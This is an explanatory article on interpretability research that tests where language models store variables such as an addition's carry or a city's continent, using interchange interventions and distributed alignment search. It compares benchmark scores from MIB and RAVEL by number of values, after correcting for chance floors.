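# Localizing many-valued and two-valued variables in language models

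## How researchers test where a language model keeps a variable

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", the network has to get from the name of a city to the name of a continent, so at some point its internal state must contain information that makes "Europe" more probable than "Asia". Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, try to locate this information by swapping part of the internal state between two runs of the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A common expectation is that such swaps succeed more often for a quantity with few possible values, such as the carry in an addition, than for one with many, such as the country a city lies in. Whether they do depends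 a good deal on what researchers swap and what they count as success.

### The residual stream and the causal account

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token of the text a transformer keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer changes that vector by adding to it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, the change at one layer is

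new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one token without using the others. Each layer only adds to the vector, so after twenty layers it is the token's starting vector plus everything those layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Anything one layer passes to a later one travels through it, so it is the natural place to search for a variable. In Llama2-7B, a model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Interpretability papers often call each of these numbers a neuron.

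The search also needs a hypothesis about what to look for. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of the others. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such a graph for two-digit addition. The two units digits determine a carry, which is 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry and the two tens digits then determine the tens digit of the answer. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it, so forcing the carry to 0 changes the answer to 32.

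A quantity in such an account is a causal variable, and the number of values it can take is its value count, or cardinality. The carry has 2 values, and the position of the right answer in a four-option question has 4. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects cities, verbs, Nobel laureates and other entities with their attributes. Among its cities, the continent has 6 values and the country has 158. These counts come from the account and the dataset, and they do not determine how much room the variable takes up inside a model, or whether the model has such a variable at all. Researchers write the account first and then look for its variables in the model, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", so the model may well solve the task in some other way.

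### Reading a variable out does not show that the model uses it

An older way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's vector as input and predicts the variable's value. Huang and colleagues did this at layer 7 of Llama2-7B, at the last token of each entity's name. For cities outside its training data, the probe predicted the right continent 96% of the time and the right country 78% of the time.

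A probe can predict an attribute accurately just because the vector identifies the entity. With familiar entities in new prompts, the same kind of probe reached 100% on nearly every attribute, including the past tense of verbs. On new verbs, it scored 0% for the past tense. This was almost inevitable, because each verb has its own past tense and the probe had never seen the labels of the new ones. The perfect score on familiar verbs therefore shows only that the vector identifies the verb, which is enough for a classifier to learn any label assigned to it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which probes did well on arbitrary labels for words, and others in which they recovered linguistic properties that the model did not need for its task.

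Even when a probe generalises properly, like the one for continents, its success shows only that the vector contains the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a disconnect between the probe and the model, which are separate networks. The model's later layers may ignore the information or use another copy of it. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and observe the model's output.

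### A swap worked through

The standard way to change an activation in these tests is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a base input and replaces the activation with the one from a run on a source input (or counterfactual input). In Huang and colleagues' example, the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city".

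The researcher first runs the model on the source sentence and saves the residual stream vector at the token "Tokyo" at some layer, say layer 16. The researcher then runs the model on the base sentence and, at layer 16, overwrites a chosen part of the vector at the token "Paris" with the matching part of the saved vector. The remaining layers run as usual. Under the causal account, setting the continent variable to its value for Tokyo and changing nothing else should make the answer "Asia". If the model now outputs "Asia" where it used to output "Europe", the chosen part carried the continent and the later layers used it.

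In the second half of the test, the researcher repeats the swap with "People in Paris speak" as the base. Changing the continent variable should not affect the language, so the model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the chosen part held information about Tokyo beyond its continent. Huang and colleagues score the two halves separately, as a Cause score and an Iso score.

An interchange intervention sets the chosen part of the base vector to a value that it takes on some real input. If a researcher instead zeroed out the part or added noise to it, the later layers would receive a vector that no input produces, and a change in the output would be hard to interpret. With an interchange intervention, the replaced part and the rest of the base vector may still form a combination that no input produces.

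The same procedure works for the carry. Mueller and colleagues use 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The source has no carry, so a successful swap changes the model's answer from 42 to 32. This result is unlikely to occur by accident, because 32 is not the right answer to either problem.

Over a set D of base and source pairs, the share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

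IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ model(b, s) = account(b, s) ]

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in D. The term model(b, s) is the model's output on base b with the chosen part set to its value on source s, and account(b, s) is the causal account's output on b with the variable set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. An IIA of 1 means every swap in D had the predicted effect.

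The baseline for IIA depends on the prompt pairs, because a swap that has no effect can still produce correct answers. Mueller and colleagues balance their city prompts so that half ask for the targeted attribute and half for a different one, and they drop the cases that the model gets wrong without a swap. A swap with no effect would be correct on all the prompts about other attributes, so it would score at least 50%. It would also score about 50% on randomly chosen addition problems, where source and base have the same carry about half the time. An IIA of 55% can therefore be close to worthless on pairs like these but respectable on pairs where every swap has to change the answer.

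### Finding the place and isolating the variable

Where a model keeps a variable can mean the layer and token, or the part of the vector there that holds only that variable. A full-vector swap, which replaces the whole vector, can only identify the layer and token. Replacing the entire "Paris" vector with the "Tokyo" vector at a suitable layer changes the continent, but also the country and the language. As Mueller and colleagues point out, a full-vector swap at the last layer and last token is bound to transfer the model's answer, because the model computes its next token directly from that vector. Success there doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

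Looking for the neurons that hold a variable can fail to isolate it, even in a network of two neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that correctly computes "A and B" for all inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

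With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the causal account predicts that swapping in A alone will make the network output "true". The two neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and the first neuron is 0.60 on the source. Swapping only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false". The network does have a separate variable for A, but it lies along a direction that involves both neurons. Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly A. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

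### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation from the swaps.

The researcher begins by fixing a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k. In practice this means trying several. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, for instance, trained at every second layer and kept the layer with the highest IIA. DAS then learns a matrix W with k rows, each as long as the residual stream vector. The rows are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Together they span a k-dimensional subspace, which is the candidate home of the variable. The swap replaces the base vector h(base) with

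h(base) + WᵀW(h(source) − h(base))

Multiplying a vector by W gives its k coordinates along the rows, and multiplying by Wᵀ turns those coordinates back into a vector of full length, so WᵀW keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. The formula projects the difference between the Tokyo and Paris vectors onto the subspace and adds the result to the Paris vector. The part of the Paris vector perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the swap in this form. If k equals the full length of the vector, the formula swaps the whole vector.

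W starts out random. For each training pair, the model finishes its run from the altered vector, and the loss is the cross-entropy against the answer the causal account predicts, which is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts W to reduce the loss. The model's weights and the causal account stay fixed; as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) puts it, "only the alignment parameters are trained". Like a probe, W is learned from labelled examples. The main difference is that changing W lowers the loss only by changing the model's output.

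The number of dimensions in the subspace, k, is hard to choose. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions for each attribute and found that 512 or 2,048 usually worked best. Mueller and colleagues set k to 16 for the carry and to an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for attributes of cities. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the subspace's direction.

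The last step is to measure IIA on pairs that were not used in training. With k = 2,048 in Llama2-7B, W holds more than eight million numbers, so it can easily fit accidental features of the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, by searching through the random structure. They take the result as a reassuring check on the method, and it is also a good reason to distrust a score obtained on training pairs. Huang and colleagues train on half of the cities and test on the others, or split the prompt templates in the same way. Training always returns some W, whether or not there is anything to find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026)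 applied Boundless DAS to the carry in two versions of a model, and the learned swaps produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

Even a high score shows only that the subspace is enough to set the variable. The subspace may hold the inputs from which later layers compute the variable, rather than the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal") with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than a judgement about them. In a different network, trained to compare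 pairs of objects, the subspace for "these two are equal" did not split in this way.

### The alternatives to DAS

Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with several other ways of choosing what to swap. Most of them first use a featurizer to map the vector to new coordinates, then select which coordinates to swap.

The full-vector swap skips both stages and replaces every coordinate. A mask over neurons keeps the original coordinates and gives each one a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes each number towards one end of that range, where the coordinate is either swapped or left alone. Because the mask doesn't rotate the vector, it would fail on the two-neuron network above.

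Principal component analysis rotates the vector to align with the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. It uses no labels for variables such as the continent or the carry, so the direction a researcher wants may be spread over many components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Huang and colleagues trained one that turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. Sparse autoencoders also learn without labels. The rebuilt vector differs slightly from the original, so Mueller and colleagues add the difference back to keep it from distorting the swap. For both principal components and autoencoder features, they then learn a mask that selects the coordinates matching the variable.

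All of these methods except the full-vector swap use the causal account to choose coordinates, but only DAS also uses it to construct them. DAS, principal components and sparse autoencoders all assume that a variable can be captured by what *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls linear features, whose values come from projecting the vector onto a line. They could therefore miss a variable that a model stores along a curve.

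## Scores for answers, pointers, carries and attributes compared

The benchmark MIB allows a fairly direct comparison between variables that take few values and those that take many, because Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on ones with 2, 4, 6, 26 and more than 150 values. Their raw scores support the common expectation in some cases and contradict it in others. The scores need a correction before comparison, because a swap that has no effect would score about 25% on one task and over 60% on another.

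### The benchmark's tasks and variables

MIB covers four models, all small by current standards: GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba, 0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (Google, 2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (Meta, 8 billion). Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who ran a competition on the benchmark, note in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that it pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the questions right. A low score for a variable therefore can't be explained by the model being unable to do the task.

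The simplest task is a multiple-choice question that contains its own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours, each labelled with a letter. In Mueller and colleagues' causal account, the model first works out the position of the right option and then fetches the letter at that position. The position is a pointer, an internal reference to a place in the prompt, and the letter is the content it retrieves. The position has 4 possible values, and the letter has 26 because the benchmark randomises the labels instead of always using A, B, C and D. A second task, ARC-Easy, has the same two variables, but its grade-school science questions require knowledge that is not in the prompt.

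Mueller and colleagues use three kinds of source input to distinguish the correct answer's position from its letter. Suppose the base input has options labelled A, B, C and D, and the second is correct, so the model answers B.

- In the first kind of source, the labels are the same but the fourth option is right. Swapping in the position should give D, and so should swapping in the letter, so these pairs cannot separate the two variables.
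- In the second kind, the right option is still the second but the labels are K, L, M and N. Swapping in the position should leave the answer at B, whereas swapping in the letter should change it to L.
- In the third kind, both differ. Swapping in the position should give D, the base's own label for the fourth option, and swapping in the letter should give N.

The other two tasks with an accuracy score are two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry, and questions about cities, where the variables are the continent, country and language. The language variable has about 150 values, roughly as many as the country variable.

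On each task, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer and a few token positions. For multiple choice, these included the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option. For addition, they were the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. They kept the best-scoring position at each layer and reported both the best layer's score and the average over layers. The best-layer score is the maximum of dozens of attempts, so it is somewhat inflated for every variable.

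### The raw scores

The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy of distributed alignment search (DAS) at the best layer, in per cent. A dash means the benchmark has no result for that model.

| Variable | Value count | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 26 | 97 | 100 | 95 |
| Answer letter, ARC-Easy | 26 | 94 | 99 | – |
| Answer position, multiple choice | 4 | 93 | 91 | 100 |
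| Answer position, ARC-Easy | 4 | 88 | 84 | – |
| Continent of a city | 6 | 85 | 83 | – |
| Language of a city | about 150 | 70 | 70 | – |
| Country of a city | 158 | 67 | 64 | – |
| Carry in an addition | 2 | 35 | 65 | – |

Positions score higher than attributes of cities, although on ARC-Easy in Llama-3.1 the position is only one point above the continent. The continent scores 13 to 19 points higher than the country and the language. Both results would be expected if variables with more values were harder to find, but the rest of the table doesn't fit that pattern. The letter, which has 26 values, scores higher than the position, which has 4, in four of five comparisons. The carry has the fewest values but scores lowest in Gemma-2 and second lowest in Llama-3.1.

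The Gemma-2 score for the carry differs between versions of the paper by Mueller and colleagues. In the conference proceedings, DAS reaches 69% at the best layer, which would put the carry level with the country and the language. A later revision gives 35%. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use the later figure because it is the one they could reproduce from the released code, and they found no other column that differs between the versions. Even in the proceedings, Mueller and colleagues saw "only faint signs of success" for the carry and suggested that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods miss.

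The letter scores highest in large part because it is both a token in the prompt and the model's output. At early layers, the vector at the correct option's label contains the letter, and at the last layer, so does the vector from which the model computes its answer. A full-vector swap, which does not isolate the variable, scores 99% to 100% on the letter at its best layer in all three models. The position is not a token in the text, so the model has to compute it, and on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 a full-vector swap transfers it only 68% to 77% of the time. The comparison between letter and position shows that having 26 values does not in itself make a variable hard to localize, but it is poor evidence that variables with more values are easier.

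Some of the gaps are also too small to support firm conclusions. Muratore and Mathis count 122 multiple-choice test pairs for the position in Gemma-2 after the benchmark drops the questions that the model gets wrong, so each pair changes the score by 0.8 points. When they repeated their own training three times at one site, the results varied by about 0.9 points. A lead of 97% over 93% amounts to about five pairs. The gaps between the continent and the country, or between the position and the carry, are far larger.

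The number of training prompts does not explain the order either. According to Arad and colleagues, the multiple-choice task, which has the best scores, has only 110 training examples, compared with 34,400 for addition and 100,000 for the cities. The number of examples per value might still matter, since a variable with 158 values could have too few examples of each.

### What a swap scores when it does nothing

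The accuracies of 67% for the country and 65% for the carry are not directly comparable, because the two tasks have different floors. A task's floor is the accuracy of a swap that has no effect, which is right on every pair for which the causal account predicts no change. The floor can be calculated from the pairs or measured, as Muratore and Mathis did, by swapping a random subspace with as many dimensions as DAS uses.

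The floor for the answer position is 33%, the score for doing nothing. The three kinds of source input have equal weight in the score. One changes only the labels, so the model's answer should stay the same, while the other two require a new answer. Muratore and Mathis measured 33% with the random subspace in every model.

Scores for the carry are harder to interpret because Mueller and colleagues describe half of its source inputs in two incompatible ways. They write that these inputs "do not change the carry-the-one variable" and, a few lines later, that they "always require a change in the output". Their example shows that the second description is correct. The base is 17 + 75, which carries, and the source is 11 + 71, which doesn't. Swapping in the source's carry should turn the answer from 92 into 82, so a swap that does nothing fails on every pair of this kind. The other half of the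 source inputs are random additions. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random additions agree on the carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.505. Doing nothing is therefore right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, or about 25% overall, which is close to the measured floor of 26%. If the first description were correct, the floor would have been about 75%, and both models' results would have been below it.

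For the cities, the prompts about other attributes alone put the floor at 50%. On that basis, the continent's 85% in Gemma-2 covers 70% of the available range, and the country's 67% covers 34%. But doing nothing is also right when the two cities have the same value, which is common with only six continents. The measured floors are 62% for the continent, 51% for the country and 55% or 57% for the language, depending on the model. If a random swap has practically no effect, these floors imply that the two cities share a continent in about 24% of the pairs that ask for the continent, and share a country in about 2% of the pairs that ask for the country. The benchmark evidently includes such pairs, and they raise the floor more for variables with few values.

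The letter's floor ranges from 18% to 31% and can't be derived as simply. This matters little because the letter's scores are close to 100%.

A score can now be expressed as the part of the range above the floor that the method covers:

share = (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

The next table applies this to the DAS scores above, using the measured floors. All figures are in per cent.

| Variable | Value count | Floor | Share, Gemma-2 | Share, Llama-3.1 | Share, Qwen-2.5 |
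|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 26 | 18–31 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Answer letter, ARC-Easy | 26 | 27–28 | 92 | 99 | – |
| Answer position, multiple choice | 4 | 33 | 90 | 87 | 100 |
| Answer position, ARC-Easy | 4 | 33 | 82 | 76 | – |
| Continent of a city | 6 | 62 | 61 | 55 | – |
| Language of a city | about 150 | 55–57 | 33 | 30 | – |
| Country of a city | 158 | 51 | 33 | 27 | – |
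| Carry in an addition | 2 | 26 | 12 | 53 | – |

The correction changes two of the comparisons. The position now clearly leads the continent. In Llama-3.1 on ARC-Easy, for example, 84% against 83% becomes 76% against 55%. The carry in Llama-3.1, which had looked no better than the country, now covers about twice as much of its range as the country does and nearly as much as the continent. The claim that the two-valued carry fails to beat the attributes is therefore true of the raw scores but only partly true of the corrected ones. In Gemma-2 the carry is still last by a wide margin, unless the figure in the proceedings is right, which would bring it to 58%.

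Correcting for the floor matters even more when scores are averaged over layers. The position averages 74% to 78% and the continent 75%, but the position in multiple choice covers about two thirds of the range between its floor and 100%, while the continent covers little more than a third.

A corrected share is not a success rate, however, because the score in the city task averages two accuracies, one for changing the targeted attribute when the prompt asks for it and one for leaving the other attributes alone. A score of 67% for the country could mean that the method changes the country only 34% of the time and never disturbs anything else, or that it changes the country every time but gets about two thirds of the other answers wrong. A full-vector swap is close to the second case. At its best layer it scores 62% on the continent, exactly the floor, because it loses as much on the other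 questions as it gains on those about the continent. The carry's pairs contain no questions about other variables that the swap should leave alone. In that respect the test is stricter for the city attributes, which partly explains their lower shares.

It is also hard to judge the effect of value count by reading down the table, because the number of values changes with the kind of task. The positions all come from multiple-choice questions, and the variables with about 150 values all come from facts about cities. Only comparisons within a task hold other factors roughly constant. MIB has two such comparisons between variables with different value counts, and their results differ. The variable with fewer values scores higher among the city attributes but usually scores lower in multiple choice.

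### Two signals with two values each

The benchmark's remaining task compares two variables with the same number of values. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a few attention heads (units within a layer that bring in information from other tokens) that make the repeated name less probable. These heads carry one signal for the subject's position in the sentence and another for the subject's name.

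Mueller and colleagues treat each signal as a variable with two values: it either matches the sentence or is inverted. They fitted a linear account of how far the model prefers the indirect object:

preference = bias + β(token) × s(token) + β(position) × s(position)

Each s is +1 if the signal matches the base sentence and −1 if the swap inverts it. The preference is the difference between the logits of the two names, where a logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The score is the mean squared difference between the preference the account predicts and the model's actual preference after the swap, so lower is better.

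DAS reaches similar errors for the position (2.20) and the token (2.08), but it removes 86% of the error for the position and only 61% for the token. These percentages use baselines from Muratore and Mathis, who report that doing nothing gives an error of 16.19 for the position and 5.39 for the token. A random subspace lowers these to 5.87 and 3.69. When Muratore and Mathis trained DAS themselves, they got 2.27 for the position, close to the published figure, but 2.93 for the token, which would be a reduction of 46%.

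An ordinary accuracy score would hide that researchers can move the position signal much more clearly than the token signal, even though both have two values and were tested in the same model on the same sentences. Inverting the position signal often changes which name the model should prefer, so doing nothing gives the predicted name only 33.3% of the time, and the reproduced DAS raises this to 79.0%. Inverting the token signal never changes the preferred name, so doing nothing is right 100% of the time, and DAS lowers this slightly to 98.8%. The token signal makes less difference to the output. A variable can have only a few values and still have too little influence for a swap to reveal it.

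### A second method on the same tasks

All the scores so far for the main tasks come from DAS, so the ranking of variables could depend on the method. Muratore and Mathis ran a different method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), on the same tasks. Like DAS, PSI learns a linear subspace and swaps it between two runs. It uses the same number of dimensions as DAS but learns from a different signal.

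DAS takes its target answers from a complete causal account. For PSI, the researcher writes only a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. For the answer position, the list contains the prompt's four labels in order. For the letter, it contains the alphabet, and for the carry in 47 + 28, it contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry. PSI then measures how the unaltered model divides probability among the listed answers on the source prompt, and trains the subspace so that the swap produces the same division on the base prompt. If the model gives the second option 80% on the source prompt, the target for that option is also 80%, whereas DAS would set it to 100%. Base and source prompts can be paired at random.

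At the best layer in multiple choice, PSI scores 98% to 100% for the letter and 91% to 100% for the position, about the same as DAS. On ARC-Easy, it raises the position score in Llama-3.1 from 84% to 92%. Muratore and Mathis attribute such gains mostly to more data and longer training, because DAS does equally well with the same budget at the site where they compared the two. For the carry, PSI reaches 46% in Gemma-2 and 64% in Llama-3.1.

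On the cities task, PSI scores lower than DAS on all three attributes, with 80% and 77% for the continent, 60% and 63% for the country, and 64% and 67% for the language. This is partly due to the training signal. The list for this task contains the names of all continents, countries and languages, and the model spreads its probability widely over them. When the variable was the continent, the model's most probable entry was correct on only 43.8% of prompts. Even the best PSI score at each layer is close to that of a random subspace, whereas in multiple choice it is high across most layers.

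With the floors taken into account, PSI covers 27% of the range for the carry in Gemma-2, against 18% for the country and 20% for the language. In Llama-3.1, it covers 51% for the carry, more than even the continent's 39%. Both methods rank the letter and the position first, but DAS places the carry in Gemma-2 below every attribute, while PSI places it above two of them. Part of this difference is due to DAS's weakness on that one task, where simpler methods that select existing coordinates or principal components also score well above it, at 43% or 44% against 35%.

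The strict scoring rule also lowers the carry's score. The answer to an addition takes up three tokens in Gemma-2, and the model must produce all of them correctly. At layer 19, PSI scores 46.3% under this rule. When the score depends only on which of the two listed sums the altered model assigns a higher probability, PSI scores 71.3%, compared with 50% for random choice. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the carry does move, but that the model often then writes a number that is neither of the two sums.

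They also break down the score for the position at layer 17 of Gemma-2 by the kind of source input. With the same training budget as PSI, DAS succeeds on 100% of pairs in which only the position differs, 89.5% of those in which only the labels differ and 85.6% of those in which both differ. The first result is the least informative, because a subspace that held the letter would do just as well on those pairs. A swap that did nothing would score 100% when only the labels differ, so the learned swap wrongly changes about one answer in ten there. The pairs in which both differ are the real test of whether the subspace holds the position rather than the letter, and 85.6% is a good result, well above anything DAS achieves for the country.

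This success depends somewhat on the prompt format. Muratore and Mathis took subspaces trained on questions labeled with capital letters and applied them, without further training, to questions with other labels. With lower-case letters in both prompts, every subspace transferred the position on 100% of pairs. With digits in the source only, the subspaces succeeded on 92% to 96%. With digits in the base, success fell to between 45% and 49%, although the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. For those prompts, the model must rely partly on something outside the subspace.

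The position, which has four values, was also much easier to set than the two-valued carry when there was no source prompt. In a further experiment on Gemma-2, Muratore and Mathis trained an edit to set the variable directly to any value they requested. The edit produced the requested option on 94.8% of held-out requests for the position. For the carry, it produced the requested sum on 63.7% or 75.0%, depending on the training loss, while guessing between the two sums would give 50%.

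MIB's leaderboard remains open, but Muratore and Mathis found no entry for addition on it. In the 2025 competition, one team's non-linear extensions of DAS raised the score for the country in Llama-3.1 from 64% to 79% but left the score for the carry at 65%. Arad and colleagues caution that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

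## Number of values and success rate across 23 attributes

MIB's two comparisons within a task are too few to establish a trend. RAVEL, the older dataset behind MIB's questions about cities, has 23 attributes with anywhere from 2 to 986 values each. Huang and colleagues ran the same methods on all 23 in one model, Llama2-7B. They published the value counts in one table and the scores in another, but did not compare the two. Later benchmarks cover only part of this range. MIB uses three of the attributes, and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses six, none of which has more than 159 values.

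### The dataset and its two tests

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* is Seattle, with the continent North America, the country United States, the language English, the latitude 48, the longitude −122 and the time zone America/Los_Angeles.

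The base prompt always asks for an attribute. The source prompt may do the same, or it may be a Wikipedia sentence that merely mentions the source entity. Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B does best. This left 2,800 entities, with an average accuracy between 94% and 97% for each entity type, so errors in recalling the attributes can explain few of the failures.

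They swap part of the residual stream vector at the last token of the entity's name. For each attribute A, they then compute three scores from the model's output after the swap:

Cause(A) = share of base prompts asking for A where the output is the source entity's value of A

Iso(A) = share of base prompts asking for another attribute B where the output is still the base entity's value of B, averaged over all such B

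Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

If the two entities always have different values of A, a swap that does nothing gets a Disentangle score of about 50%, all of it from the Iso half. Replacing the whole vector scores lower, at about 40%.

Plain DAS trains its subspace to raise the Cause score only. Huang and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which penalises changes to the other attributes:

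loss = loss on prompts asking for A + average loss on prompts asking for each other attribute

This version, multi-task DAS, had the highest overall Disentangle score of all the methods they tried.

Each method is tested on unseen entities with familiar prompt templates, and on unseen templates with familiar entities. In each test, half of the entities or templates are used for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test. Multi-task DAS reaches an overall Disentangle score of 60.1% on unseen entities and 65.6% on unseen templates.

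### The scores beside the value counts

The table lists the attributes by value count. The two Cause columns give scores for multi-task DAS. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe at layer 7 on unseen entities. All scores are percentages.

| Attribute | Value count | Cause, unseen entities | Cause, unseen wordings | Probe, unseen entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (object) | 2 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 75 |
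| Size (object) | 4 | 19.5 | 46.0 | 86 |
| Gender (laureate) | 4 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 93 |
| Continent (city) | 6 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 96 |
| Field (laureate) | 7 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 82 |
| Gender bias (occupation) | 9 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 17 |
| Color (object) | 12 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 49 |
| Category (object) | 29 | 49.8 | 73.0 | 90 |
| Country of birth (laureate) | 81 | 28.0 | 72.8 | 63 |
| Award year (laureate) | 118 | 4.0 | 27.4 | 8 |
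| Latitude (city) | 122 | 47.6 | 57.0 | 18 |
| Work location (occupation) | 128 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 44 |
| Birth year (laureate) | 145 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 1 |
| Country (city) | 158 | 65.6 | 70.7 | 78 |
| Language (city) | 159 | 51.7 | 20.0 | 60 |
| Time zone (city) | 267 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 68 |
| Industry (occupation) | 280 | 17.5 | 38.7 | 43 |
| Longitude (city) | 317 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 13 |
| Duty (occupation) | 650 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 6 |
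| Definition (verb) | 986 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 3 |
| Past tense (verb) | 986 | 1.2 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Pronunciation (verb) | 986 | 25.0 | 44.0 | 0 |
| Singular (verb) | 986 | 2.5 | 24.3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues don't report averages by value count or correlations, so those below are new calculations from their figures. On unseen entities, the mean Cause score is 52% for the 7 attributes with at most 12 values and 27% for the other 16. On unseen wordings, the means are 67% and 41%. The rank correlation between value count and score is −0.53 on unseen entities and −0.64 on unseen wordings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order of the attributes by value count is exactly the reverse of their order by score, and 0 would mean that the two orders have no consistent relation. Attributes with more values therefore tend to have lower scores.

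The exceptions are large. On unseen entities, texture (2 values) has a Cause score of 46.5% and size (4 values) has 19.5%, while time zone (267 values) has 62.4%. The pattern also differs between entity types. For laureates, scores on unseen entities fall without exception as the number of values rises, from 78% for gender to 2% for birth year. Physical objects show no such order. Category has the most values of their four attributes, but it has the highest score in both tests.

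### What the correlation consists of

Verbs account for much of the trend. The four verb attributes have the most values, and most of their scores are near the bottom. Without them, the rank correlation weakens to −0.51 on unseen wordings and −0.35 on unseen entities. The latter could easily arise by chance among 19 attributes.

A swap can change a verb's past tense, despite the low scores for verbs. Plain DAS changed it to the source's value on 92.0% of prompts about unseen verbs, but left the other attributes intact on only 11.9%, so in effect it replaced the verb. Multi-task DAS, whose training penalizes such side effects, left the other attributes intact on 88.4% but changed the past tense on only 1.2%. Its average Disentangle score on unseen verbs is 49.5%, about what a swap would score by doing nothing. When training cannot find a way to change one attribute alone, a subspace that changes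 almost nothing is close to the best compromise.

Much the same happens across the whole dataset. The rank correlation between value count and plain DAS's Cause score almost disappears, at −0.07 on unseen entities and −0.09 on unseen wordings. (Without the verbs, it is −0.17 and −0.25.) Attributes with many values are therefore only slightly harder to change than attributes with few, but the trend is clearer when the change must not disturb anything else.

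The type of entity matters at least as much as the number of values. On unseen entities, the five city attributes with more than 100 values average 55%, whereas the three object attributes with at most 12 values average 29%. On unseen wordings, the two groups score about the same. Part of the city attributes' advantage may come from the choice of layer, because Huang and colleagues swapped city attributes at layer 16 and all others at layer 7. When they tried different layers for a city's country, subspaces from early layers failed on unseen cities, and the Cause score became fairly high only from layer 8. Layer 7 may still be the best choice for verbs and objects, but the table compares different layers as well as different attributes.

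The value counts are rough because they count distinct answers in the dataset. For example, a laureate's gender has four values, "his", "male", "female" and "her", which are two genders in two grammatical forms. Time zone has 267 values but scores nearly as high as continent, which may be because most time zones begin with the name of a continent. If the answer is "Asia/Shanghai", a swap that transfers only the continent already gets the first part right.

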